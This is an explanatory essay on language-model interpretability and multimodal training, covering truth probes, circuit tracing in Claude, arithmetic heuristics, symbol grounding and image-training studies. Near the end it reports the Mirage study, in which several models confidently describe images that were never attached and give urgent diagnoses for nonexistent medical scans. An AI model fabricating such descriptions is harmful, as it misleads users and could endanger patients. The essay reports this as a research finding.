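In the four-token experiment, "truth" means the attribute that most often follows a subject in the training data. If most documents continue "Bats are" with "blind", the same mechanism would store "blind" as the answer and treat "not blind" as the mismatch. The wrong attributes were also random, so no single wrong answer could become common, as real misconceptions tend to.

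*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests a hypothesis about why a network might favour correct solutions over wrong ones. The training data contained each maths problem twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, and in another they followed a single false rule for each type of problem. Minimising the prediction loss is equivalent to finding a short code for the data. One correct method covers thousands of problems, whereas a network has to memorise random errors one by one. A consistent false rule is about as compact as the true one, so a network should learn it just as well.

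The first version of the paper presented evidence for this explanation, but the current version withdraws it and keeps compression only as a motivation. One problem was that the usual measure of a preference for truth compares the correct answer with only one wrong answer. If half the answers in the data are correct and the rest are split evenly among ten errors, a model that only copies these frequencies gives 0.5 to the correct answer and 0.05 to each wrong one. It therefore passes every comparison without any preference for truth. Krestnikov now compares the correct answer with all the possible wrong ones together, and a frequency-copying model scores exactly 50% on that measure.

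A model with 86 million parameters scored 59% against random errors, compared with 87% on the old measure. It scored 49% against a consistent false rule, showing no preference. The result was similar for Wikipedia paragraphs when every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The one exception was a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem, and Krestnikov has no explanation for it.

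A further experiment kept the same set of possible wrong answers but used a digit in the problem to determine which one appeared. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, the correct answer's share fell from about 55% with unpredictable errors to about 44% with predictable ones. The correct answer still ranked above the wrong answer that the digit selected. It isn't clear whether the drop reflects a shift towards the false answers or only lower certainty about the correct one.

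Prediction seems to filter out errors that are hard to predict, such as typos and slips of arithmetic, but to do little about predictable ones, such as a myth that everyone tells in the same way. The more common a false rule was in the training data, the more often the model ranked solutions that followed it higher. When those solutions made up 60% of the data, the model ranked them higher in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% it did so in 90%. These are small models trained on artificial maths, and Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial ones.

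### Where truth directions break down

If a network had a general signal for truth, a probe fitted to one kind of statement should work on others. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tested this in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, using every layer of two Llama models and two of Google's Gemma 2 models, all open and with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their statements ranged from single facts about cities to equations with three operations. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, random guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0.

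The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B. Where no layer is given, they come from layer 25 of 32.

| Statement | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | Paris is in France | Near-perfect from layer 4 |
| Negated fact | Paris is not in Australia | One-fact probe scores about 0 in layers 4–10, then recovers |
| Counting over five cities | Exactly two of these five are in Germany | 0.82 with its own probe, 0.57 with a probe from two-city lists |
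| One-step arithmetic | 37 + 15 = 52 | Strong with its own probe, but only in later layers |
| Three-step arithmetic | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | Below 0.65 with a probe from two-step equations |

The reversal on negated sentences suggests that the probe may be detecting whether the city and country match. "Paris is not in Australia" is true, but its city and country don't match, so a match signal would track truth on plain statements and be reversed on negated ones. The subtraction in Ravfogel's small network computes something similar. By the middle layers of Llama, the probe for plain statements also works on negated ones, so the network does seem to combine the match with the word "not". A researcher who tested only plain statements at layer 5 would have missed the reversal and reported an excellent truth direction.

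Some results favour a more general signal. A probe fitted to one-step sums averaged 0.96 on the statements about cities, though sums and cities have little vocabulary in common. With a question such as "Is the following correct?" in the prompt, the average rose to 1.0. But the question also changed the direction. For simple facts, the directions with and without it were almost at right angles, so a probe fitted in one setting may be of little use in the other.

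The probes did worse as the number of steps grew, even when the task was only to count over a list of three cities. Perhaps the model hadn't worked out whether these statements were true, but that can't fully explain the results for five-city lists, since a probe fitted to those lists did fairly well. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers, so we don't know whether the signal fades on the same problems that the models get wrong. They also looked only for linear signals at the last token, and the harder statements were longer, so they could have missed a more scattered truth signal.

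### Intermediate steps in a single pass

To count as reasoning, a model must connect the evidence, the steps and the answer. A probe can't show these connections, so researchers look for them by tracing how one part of the model's internal activity affects another, then changing a part and observing the output.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated jobs, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas, or words that rhyme with "it". For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of which features strengthen or weaken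 which others. Because the graph describes the substitute, they tested it by suppressing or boosting the same features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph.

In one prompt, the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin" without first writing anything about Texas. According to the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

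The swap is the strongest part of this evidence. If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, changing its intermediate representation from Texas to California should not make it answer Sacramento. The intermediate step depends on the prompt, affects the answer and still works when its contents come from another prompt, so this case fits the working definition of reasoning, though on a small scale.

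The model also uses some of these steps in more than one language. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, it used many of the same features in each language to represent smallness and opposites. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in whichever language it was asked in. Anthropic reports in its summary of the work that the proportion of features Haiku shares between languages is more than twice that of a smaller model.

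The study also found planning in a model that writes one token at a time. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" there changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In a sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted a planned word of their own choosing, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. Claude has also been through post-training, so this planning may not come from pretraining alone.

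These are selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found planned words in only about half of the poems. Even the successful graphs cover a small fraction of what the model was doing. The examples show that such steps exist in at least one commercial model, but not how common they are.

### Arithmetic from many rough rules

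In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that a real network contained neither of the two adding programs described earlier, a lookup table and column addition.

The researchers studied four open models, mainly Llama3-8B, on problems such as "226 − 68 =". To find which components mattered, they first ran the model on an unrelated problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and stored its activity. They then ran the original problem, replaced one component's activity with the stored version, and measured how far the probabilities moved from 158 towards 38. A component that moves them a lot is doing some of the arithmetic. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to account for most of the model's performance.

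Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when the answer had a particular remainder on division. No single rule produces 158, but each adds a little to its score, and enough of them together give 158 the highest score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", and they matched 91% of the important neurons to such rules.

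They also tested whether the rules affected the model's answers. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had less effect on other problems. When the model got a sum wrong, it had enough relevant rules, but they added too little weight to the correct answer. Column addition would instead produce errors such as a missed carry.

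Claude's addition looks similar. For 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found one pathway that estimated the sum as roughly 92 and another that used the final 6 and 9 to work out that the sum ends in 5. Combining them gives 95. The features for the last digit also appeared in unexpected places. The "6 + 9" feature, for example, was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication is 1959 plus the volume number. Replacing it with a "9 + 9" feature changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

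Whether a bag of heuristics counts as reasoning depends on how far it generalizes. It responds to the numbers in the problem and determines the answer, and the *Polymer* example shows that parts of it work well outside ordinary sums. But unlike column addition, it isn't guaranteed to work for every pair of numbers. Nikankin and colleagues point out that their models read numbers up to about 1,000 as single tokens, and that models that read one digit at a time might do arithmetic differently. Their finding also concerns answers given immediately, without written working.

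### Predicting orbits without gravity

Good rules of thumb can produce almost perfect predictions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions from earlier ones, recorded at regular intervals. On systems it had never encountered, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

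Newton's law explains these orbits by a force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. To see whether the network had found anything like this law, the researchers trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. Its forces were poor, although a network that already tracked masses and distances should have needed few examples. The researchers then used software to search for a formula that fit the network's forces. For one sample of solar systems, the best fit was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass. Four other samples gave four other formulas, all just as strange. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

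Vafa and colleagues found a related result with the board game Othello. They trained networks to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves, which the networks did well, and then trained them further to output the board. The boards often contained mistakes, but the legal moves on the mistaken board frequently matched those on the real one, so the networks had kept enough of the board to get the next move right. Earlier researchers had used probes to read the board from similar networks, but Vafa and colleagues note that a probe can't show which of the many things readable from a network the network uses. They instead test what a network does when it has to learn something new.

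Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how Vafa's network received its data. Each coordinate was represented as one of 7,000 tokens, and the network started training with no information that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, its internal map of space was blurred, and a network without accurate distances can't work out a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added some random noise to make the network robust to its own errors.

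The representations that formed next depended on how many earlier positions the network could use. When it could use 100, probes could read the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly but the force only roughly. When it could use two, the reverse was true. The network with the longer history worked in a way that resembled Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, while the other was closer to Newton's explanation in terms of force. The Keplerian network also predicted better over long stretches, so a developer comparing their losses would have picked the one from which probes could read the force only roughly.

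Liu and colleagues relied on probes, so Vafa's objection applies to their work too. The network may not use the force that a probe can read from it. The objection is weaker here than usual, because a network given two positions can hardly predict the third without computing something equivalent to the force. But nobody has shown that this network would do better on a new task involving forces.

Taken with the Dallas example, these experiments suggest that training a network to predict leads it to build whatever representation works well enough given its data and design. This can be a step a person would recognise or just a curve that happens to fit the data. Gemini has a large advantage over the orbit models because its training data surely include many explanations of Newton's law, but it might state the law correctly and still not use it to predict where a ball will land.

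### Does anything check the answer?

A working check would have to respond to likely errors and then change what the model writes. Truth directions don't show that a model has such a check. Poulis and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes disagreed with a model's output, and the probes were often better calibrated when the model was uncertain. In those cases, the network contained useful information about the truth that its answer didn't reflect. Researchers did change Llama's answers by pushing it along its truth direction, but this doesn't show that the model makes such corrections on its own.

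Claude has the closest thing to a built-in check. Lindsey and colleagues gave it an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he plays. Claude declined to answer. A group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default whenever a user asks a question. For a familiar name such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress them, and the model answers "basketball". With Batkin, nothing suppressed them. When the researchers activated the "known entity" features artificially, Claude named a sport for Batkin, apparently at random.

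This signal affects the output and prevents some hallucinations. But it responds to whether a name is familiar, before there is an answer to check, and a model can recognise a name without knowing the fact the user wants. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. Active "known entity" features had weakened the "can't answer" features. When the "known entity" features were suppressed strongly enough, Claude declined to answer.

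The mechanism also depends a good deal on post-training. When the researchers gave Claude the start of a sentence about Batkin to continue, instead of a question, it wrote that he plays pickleball, as the pretraining objective would lead one to expect. Post-training seems to have connected Claude's ability to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones to its habit of declining to answer. This account is incomplete, because the researchers needed unusually strong interventions to produce some of the effects, and activating the features for unknown names wasn't enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan.

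None of these experiments measured how often an internal signal catches errors across a broad set of new questions, including false answers about familiar subjects. The phrase "the model has an internal sense of truth" therefore fairly describes some activity that researchers can read inside the network, but it overstates how reliable that activity is known to be.

### Open models and Gemini

All of these methods need access to a network's internal activity. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models, so anyone with suitable hardware can probe them or switch parts of them off, but it doesn't publish Gemini's. Outsiders can send Gemini a prompt and study the response, but they can't check whether it links Dallas to Austin through a Texas feature. Anthropic's researchers could check this in Claude because their company owns the model, and Google's researchers have the same access to Gemini.

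Gemini plausibly contains mechanisms similar to those found in Gemma, since both are transformers from the same company. Assuming more than that would be risky because the Gemma 2 models that Poulis and colleagues studied have at most 9 billion parameters and take only text, while Gemini 3 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model trained on images, sound and video.

Researchers have begun to apply the same methods to open models that accept images. Anthropic had already reported in 2024 that features in Claude 3 Sonnet for particular people and places responded to pictures of them as well as to their names in many languages, so images and text apparently lead to some of the same internal representations. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies graphs and interventions like those in the Dallas example to Google's Gemma 3 4B. *Counting Circuits* (2026) looks for the parts of vision-language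 models that count objects. It also describes earlier evidence that these models gather information about an object at the last token of the prompt, much as text-only models do when they recall a fact.

An image can affect an answer without providing the evidence for it. If someone asks about the colour of a car, the road around it might influence the answer more than the car does. *Where To Look?* (2026) therefore compares the image tokens that most affect an answer with the region that the question is about. It also tests whether the part of the network that processes images preserves the information about which ends of tangled strings connect. The test pictures keep the strings' paths fixed while changing their appearance. If the image-processing part loses this information, reasoning in later layers cannot recover it from the picture.

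## What training on images, sound and video adds

A transformer works on a sequence of vectors, so developers have to turn each picture into vectors first. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses one of the simplest methods. The software cuts an image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a patch contains 3,072 numbers. A single learned layer turns these into one vector of the same length as the vectors for text tokens, and the patch vectors take the picture's place in the document. The network can then combine a patch with a word in the same way that it combines two words.

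A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens. The limit is 1,536 tokens, and the software shrinks larger pictures to fit, so fine print can disappear before the network runs.

### Attached or trained together

Most developers of vision-language models join two already trained networks, an image encoder and a language model, with a small adapter. Lee and Hwang (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*. Developers first train only the adapter, using captioned pictures, so that it maps the encoder's output close to the vectors for the matching words. They then train the adapter and the language model together on questions about pictures. The language model therefore learns about horses, for example, from text before it learns which pictures go with that knowledge.

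In "native" multimodal training, one network learns from text and pictures from the start, so both can shape its representation of, say, a horse. The term can also cover systems that include a previously trained part. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, a study from Meta and New York University, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a network from scratch on text, images and video, but usually passed the images through a frozen encoder that had already learned from images and text.

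Google describes Gemini as natively multimodal. The architecture section of *Gemini 2.5* credits better image and video understanding to changes in "vision processing" without describing them, so we can't tell from either whether Gemini has a separately trained encoder. Google says Gemini 2.5 can use 66 tokens per video frame, about as many as in a short paragraph, instead of 258. This lets about three hours of video fit into a million tokens instead of one hour.

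### How much looking can save

The loss for an answer *A* of *T* tokens, given a question *Q* and an image *I*, is the same cross-entropy as for text, with the image added to the context:

*L*(*A* | *Q*, *I*) = −(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(*a*ₜ | *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *Q*, *I*)

Suppose the training data contain many questions like "Is there a dog in this picture?", and the answer is "yes" 90% of the time. A model that ignores the pictures does best by giving "yes" a probability of 0.9. Its loss is then 0.15 bits when the answer is "yes" and 3.32 bits when it is "no", or 0.47 bits on average. A model that reads every picture perfectly has no loss, so using the pictures can reduce the average loss by at most 0.47 bits per question. This maximum would be 1 bit if "yes" and "no" were equally common, and 0.08 bits if "yes" were right 99% of the time.

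More generally, the best possible predictor that gets only the question has an average loss equal to the entropy of the answer given the question, *H*(*A* | *Q*). With the image as well, the lowest possible loss is *H*(*A* | *Q*, *I*). The most that the image can save is the difference,

*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *I*)

This is the information the image adds about the answer beyond what the question gives. (These are totals for the whole answer, which the loss above divides by *T*.) Adding the image may reduce a real model's total loss by more than this, but only if the model was predicting poorly from the question alone, and better predictions from the question could have achieved the extra reduction without the image.

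In training, a model therefore benefits from looking at a picture only where guessing without it fails. In the dog example, about 70% of the possible reduction in loss comes from the one picture in ten without a dog. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) gives a more extreme example. A model learns from text alone that chickens have two legs. If nearly every chicken in its training pictures also has two legs, counting the legs barely improves its predictions.

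Lee and Hwang measured how much a picture helped LLaVA-1.5, an open model, predict each word by comparing the model's loss with the picture and with a blurred copy. The clear picture lowered the loss by 6.08 for "black" and 3.59 for "white", which corresponds to making these words about 440 and 36 times as likely. It made almost no difference for "a" and "of". They then trained models only on the examples and words for which the picture helped most. These models relied less on guesses from the wording, despite learning from far fewer words. This suggests that training gives models only a weak incentive to use the picture partly because of the data developers choose, which they can change.

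Many designs also compute the loss only on text tokens, as Wu and colleagues do. Details in a picture then affect the loss only if some text depends on them. Tong and colleagues add a second loss for the pictures. They mix random noise into an image's vectors and train the network to predict how to remove it, which rewards the network for capturing details that no caption mentions.

### Whether pictures give words a meaning

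The idea that a system needs something besides symbols is older than language models. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. This would be very hard for someone who already speaks another language, though people who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar. Harnad thought it would be impossible for someone with no first language, because every definition would lead only to more unknown symbols. The symbol grounding problem, as he called it, is how symbols can mean something to the system that uses them, and not just to the people who read its output.

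Bender and Koller also require something outside language, and the photographs in Gemini's training data may not provide it. A photograph reaches the network as another list of numbers, so a sceptic can say that training on captions and pixels only connects one kind of form to another.

Harnad also thought that connecting a camera to a computer would not be enough to give its words meaning, because something still has to pick out the horses in the image. He proposed learned detectors for the features that distinguish horses from anything they might be confused with, and considered neural networks a natural way to learn them. The word "horse" would get its meaning from such a detector, and a system could then build new meanings by combining grounded words, as in "a zebra is a horse with stripes". Anthropic found internal features in Claude that respond both to a person's name and to their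 photograph. By Harnad's standard, a model with such features is much closer to being grounded than a text-only model.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that some text-only models can refer to things in the world. They distinguish five things that people mean by "grounding", including links to the senses and links between words. They consider reference the central one, meaning that an internal state is about something in the world. In their view, reference depends on the right causal history. Text provides part of that history because people wrote it after encountering things, and feedback from human raters adds to it by rewarding answers partly for fitting the facts.

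They also argue that training on images does not guarantee that a model's words refer to things in the world. A network that learns which captions tend to come with which pictures is still learning what occurs together, just across two kinds of data.

Coelho Mollo and Millière avoid claiming that this kind of grounding is evidence of understanding, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what it achieves if it isn't. Grounding doesn't guarantee that what a model says is true. A person can refer to Aristotle and be wrong about everything he did. Similarly, even if Gemini's word "horse" refers to horses, its sentences about horses can still be false. Coelho Mollo and Millière also explicitly don't claim that these models have any conception of truth or falsity.

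### Do text and images lead to the same picture of the world?

Adding images might change little if text already contains most of the world's structure. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a similar idea in 2024, the "Platonic representation hypothesis". *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises it as the claim that images, texts and sounds are partial views of one underlying reality, and that as models improve, their internal representations converge on the structure of that reality, whichever kind of data they learn from.

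Huh's group tested this with 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that an image model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model trained only on text, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap was larger for more capable language models.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with more pictures to choose from. With 1,024 pictures, the overlap was 0.135, or between one and two of the ten neighbours. With 15 million, it was 0.008, or fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. This is partly because the larger test is harder. In a small collection, the closest match to a photo of a car may be the only other car, so the image model and the language model both find it. In a collection of millions, the image model can find a car photographed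 from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. But two image models, or two language models, still agreed well on the larger collections, so the difficulty of the test can't explain the whole drop.

The broad pattern of agreement between text and images was more stable, staying about the same at every collection size when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. Agreement rose with caption length up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words, then levelled off well below the agreement between two image models. Smaller tests with sound and video gave similar results.

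Later work slightly favours Huh but doesn't restore the original claim. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) points out that the quirks of a single caption affect the measured agreement, and proposes a correction. Koepke and colleagues had found that the tendency of more capable language models to agree more with image models levels off in recent models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, find that the trend continues if the captions are clean and informative enough, but that agreement between text and images remains far below agreement within one kind of data. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different kinds of data share a structure but rejects the Platonic explanation for it.

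It seems that a network can learn from text roughly how things in the world are related, such as that cars are more like lorries than cats, and that images lead to finer distinctions that captions don't reproduce. This is some reason to expect images to add something. It is weaker evidence that what the networks learn is true, because agreement between two networks isn't evidence that either is right. Koepke and colleagues note that we should expect broad agreement from models trained on overlapping internet data.

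### Training with and without images

A more direct approach is to train the same network with and without images and compare the results on text. Wu and colleagues trained models of six sizes on 250 billion text tokens, plus up to 75 billion tokens from documents with images. Average scores on 16 text benchmarks hardly changed, but the larger models trained on images did better on mazes and maps described entirely in words.

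The extra documents also contained extra text, which could have caused the improvement. In a follow-up, *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each model on the same text in the same order, including all the captions. One version received the real images, and the other received the same blank vector in place of every image patch. Real images lowered the loss on text tokens in documents with images, and the gap grew from about 3% to 8% as the researchers used more computation. On plain text, the losses differed by at most about 0.1%, in either direction.

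The largest models, with 3 billion active parameters, gave these results on spatial problems posed only in words:

| Measure | Trained with real images | Trained with blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all spatial tasks | 44.3% | 39.9% |
| Stacking blocks into a target arrangement | 27.6% | 21.0% |
| Tower-building with 5 to 12 blocks | 16.6% | 13.0% |
| Valid plans that missed the goal | 523 | 1,121 |
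| Plans that failed on an impossible move | 882 | 427 |

This is good evidence that training on pictures can improve a skill that the model then uses without them. The test had no images, so the model can't have read the answer off one. The improvement is modest, but it also fits the part of the working definition of reasoning about whether a method carries over to unfamiliar cases.

The last two rows show that models trained on images stopped short of the goal less often, but more often tried something impossible, such as picking up a block with another on top of it. They seem to have become better at working towards the final arrangement, but not at checking whether each move was allowed. According to the paper, predicting text doesn't explicitly enforce such rules. The overall advantage was 3.6 points in a model with 128 million active parameters, about 1.2 in two larger ones and 4.4 in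 the largest. Because it varied so irregularly, we can't easily extrapolate it to a model the size of Gemini.

There is less evidence that multimodal training improves factual accuracy. *More Than Seeing* included two sets of trivia questions in its benchmarks, but it names coding, general understanding and common sense as the areas where images helped, not factual knowledge. Images are unlikely to help much with obscure facts. For example, a portrait doesn't show the sitter's birthday, so the model still has to guess it.

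Tong and colleagues, with LeCun among the senior authors, reached a similar conclusion about video's effect on language. They trained one model on 520 billion text tokens and others on the same amount of text plus about as much other material. Adding video without captions left the model's predictions of ordinary web text as good as before, or very slightly better. Adding captioned images made them slightly worse, apparently because captions are written in a different style from other text. A model can therefore train on an enormous amount of video without becoming noticeably better at predicting text. This doesn't contradict LeCun's view that machines need video to understand the physical world, since predicting web text is a poor test of physical understanding.

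Training on text can also improve a model's answers about images. The AI company Mistral trained its Magistral models with reinforcement learning on text alone. *Magistral* (2025) reports that scores rose by 5 points to 70% on MMMU, a set of exam-style questions with images, and by 12 points to 52% on a harder version that puts the question inside the image. The largest improvements were on science questions that need reasoning in words. A better score on an image benchmark can therefore come from better reasoning about what the model has already read from the image.

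### Models that generate video

Video seems a promising source of knowledge about how the world behaves because, unlike text, unedited footage shows only things that happened. A network that predicts the next frames well has to get the motion of falling cups and turning wheels roughly right, even if nobody has described it.

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Google DeepMind, 2025) claims that video models can learn and reason "zero-shot", meaning without training for the specific task. The researchers gave Veo 3, Google's video generator, a starting picture and a written instruction, and it produced an eight-second video. For a maze, the video should show something moving to the exit without crossing a wall. Each frame could then serve as an intermediate step, like a written line in a calculation.

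It is hard to know which part of the system solved the problem. Before Veo generates a video, a language model rewrites the user's instruction, and the researchers acknowledge that some solutions probably came from this model. They treated the two models as a single system, but they also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the starting images for a few key tasks, including mazes, and it couldn't solve them reliably on its own. This makes it more likely that the video model helped solve those tasks.

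Ziyu Guo and colleagues tested the claim the following month with visual puzzles called MME-CoF. Veo 3 showed promise at keeping objects and movements consistent over short stretches, but did poorly when a puzzle required a long chain of causes and effects, exact geometry or abstract logic. Guo's group concluded that video models were not yet reliable reasoners on their own.

An earlier experiment by Bingyi Kang and colleagues suggests one reason. They trained video generators on simulated objects that moved and collided according to simple laws. The generators predicted the motion almost perfectly under conditions like those in training but broke those laws under other conditions, apparently because they imitated the most similar training example instead of applying a law. Vafa's orbit model also predicted well without learning the law behind the motion.

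These tests are now old, and Google has newer video models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (May 2026) lists the ability to "simulate real-world physics" among the model's uses, but also says the model still has difficulty with complex motion and consistency across edits. Google deferred the evaluation results until the model's release to developers, so the card has no measurements to support the physics claim.

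Tong and colleagues tested video prediction by using it to plan a robot's route. Their model receives four frames from the robot's camera and a movement written as text, then predicts what the camera will show next. A separate program tests 120 candidate sequences of movements at a time, searching for the one whose predicted final view looks most like a picture of the goal. Training on half robot data and half general video gave better routes than training on robot data alone with the same total number of tokens. In another test, robot data had to make up only about 1% of the training mix. The predictions in this system depend on the evidence and affect a decision, which a realistic-looking clip alone can't show. However, the separate program, rather than the network, compares the predictions with the goal.

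### More evidence, but no built-in check

Multimodal training gives a model more evidence that it could check its statements against, but doesn't by itself make the model check them. To do so, the model would have to compare a statement with the image and change the statement if the two didn't match. The loss rewards this comparison only to the extent that it improves predictions, and it improves them very little when the model can predict the answer from the text alone.

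Training could still produce something like a check as a side effect, as it produced the truth signal in Ravfogel's small network. If a caption starts by describing the wrong animal, the rest of it probably misdescribes the picture too, so detecting the mismatch might help a network predict the rest.

LLaVA's probabilities change when a sentence doesn't match the picture. Lee and Hwang gave it the sentence "A white cat sitting on the floor next to his bowl" with different pictures. Compared with a blurred image, a matching picture made the sentence's tokens about 2.5 times as likely on average, while a picture of a dog made them about 1.7 times less likely. Anyone who can run the model twice and compare the probabilities could use this as a rough check of whether a sentence matches a picture, but the result doesn't show that the model makes this comparison when it writes an answer.

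Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, provide some evidence that models can have the right information and not use it. They asked models to fill in blanks in sentences such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach". In the picture, the women are playing soccer and some men are playing volleyball, but the wording suggests volleyball. Fang and colleagues looked at cases where Gemma 3 4B gave the same wrong answer with and without the picture. In 93% of these cases, the model correctly answered "yes" when asked whether the right activity was in the picture. But it rejected the wrong description, such as the women playing volleyball, only 16% of the time.

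However, a model that tends to say "yes" would also do well on the first kind of question and badly on the second. When the picture corrected the model's first guess, the model rejected the wrong description 60% of the time. A habit of saying "yes" therefore can't account for all of its answers, but it may explain part of the gap.

*Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) reports that multimodal reasoning models tend to rely more on the text they have already written than on the image. Some models also describe images they were not given. Many false statements, such as a wrong birthday, are about things no picture could settle.

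## Whether answers depend on the image and read it correctly

The simplest way to check whether a model uses a picture is to take the picture away. For *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University wrote 200 questions about images, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", and sent them to models with no images attached. The questions covered 20 subjects, from chest X-rays to paintings. A response counted as a mirage if it described the image without expressing doubt or mentioning that there wasn't one. (GPT-5 did the sorting.)

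The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most of the models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate reading BYR 3342 and a crowd of exactly 98 people. When asked which planet or other object a picture showed, GPT-4.1 described the rings of Saturn, Gemini the ice cap of Mars and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the craters of the Moon.

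The group also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose nonexistent medical images, 200 times for each of five kinds of image. Its answers gave diseases much more often than normal findings, and many of the diseases were urgent, such as melanoma or a severe type of heart attack. The prompt stated that one image was attached, so this partly tests whether the model relies on a false statement in its prompt. But an app could easily send the same prompt after a failed upload. The models flagged missing images more often in ordinary chat apps than through the programming interface, until the researchers added a similar line about attachments to the chat prompts.

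### How much of a score survives

Asadi and colleagues ran a no-image test on six existing benchmarks. They gave four models the questions with and without the images or videos, then divided each model's accuracy without them by its accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their scores. The figure for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

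The paper gives enough detail to work out Gemini's figures for three of the benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the exam-style MMMU, Gemini 3 Pro answered 772 of 1,730 questions (44.6%) correctly without images. It scored 81.0% with images, so its score without them was 55% as high.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (4 options) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% |
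| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (5 options) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% |
| MicroVQA (5 options) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% |

On all three, the newer model did better with images and worse without them, as we would expect if it relied more on the images. It may also have declined to answer more often without images, but the counts don't separate refusals from wrong answers.

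These numbers don't fit one of the paper's main claims, that every model on every benchmark scored more points without images than the images added. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images, and the images added 36.7 points. On the medical questions of MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images, and the images added 39.9 points. Perhaps the claim rests on a different set of runs.

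The ratio also includes lucky guesses. Random guessing among four options scores 25%, which is 31% of Gemini 3 Pro's full score on MMMU-Pro. If we count only the accuracy above 25%, the model kept 19.6 of 56 points, or 35%.

That is still a lot for questions that should require a picture, especially since MMMU-Pro was designed to exclude questions that text-only models could answer. Some of it must come from general knowledge and some from language priors (what can be guessed from a question's wording). Contamination (test questions in the training data) may also contribute. Gemini 3 Pro's no-image accuracy rose when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned something about the datasets.

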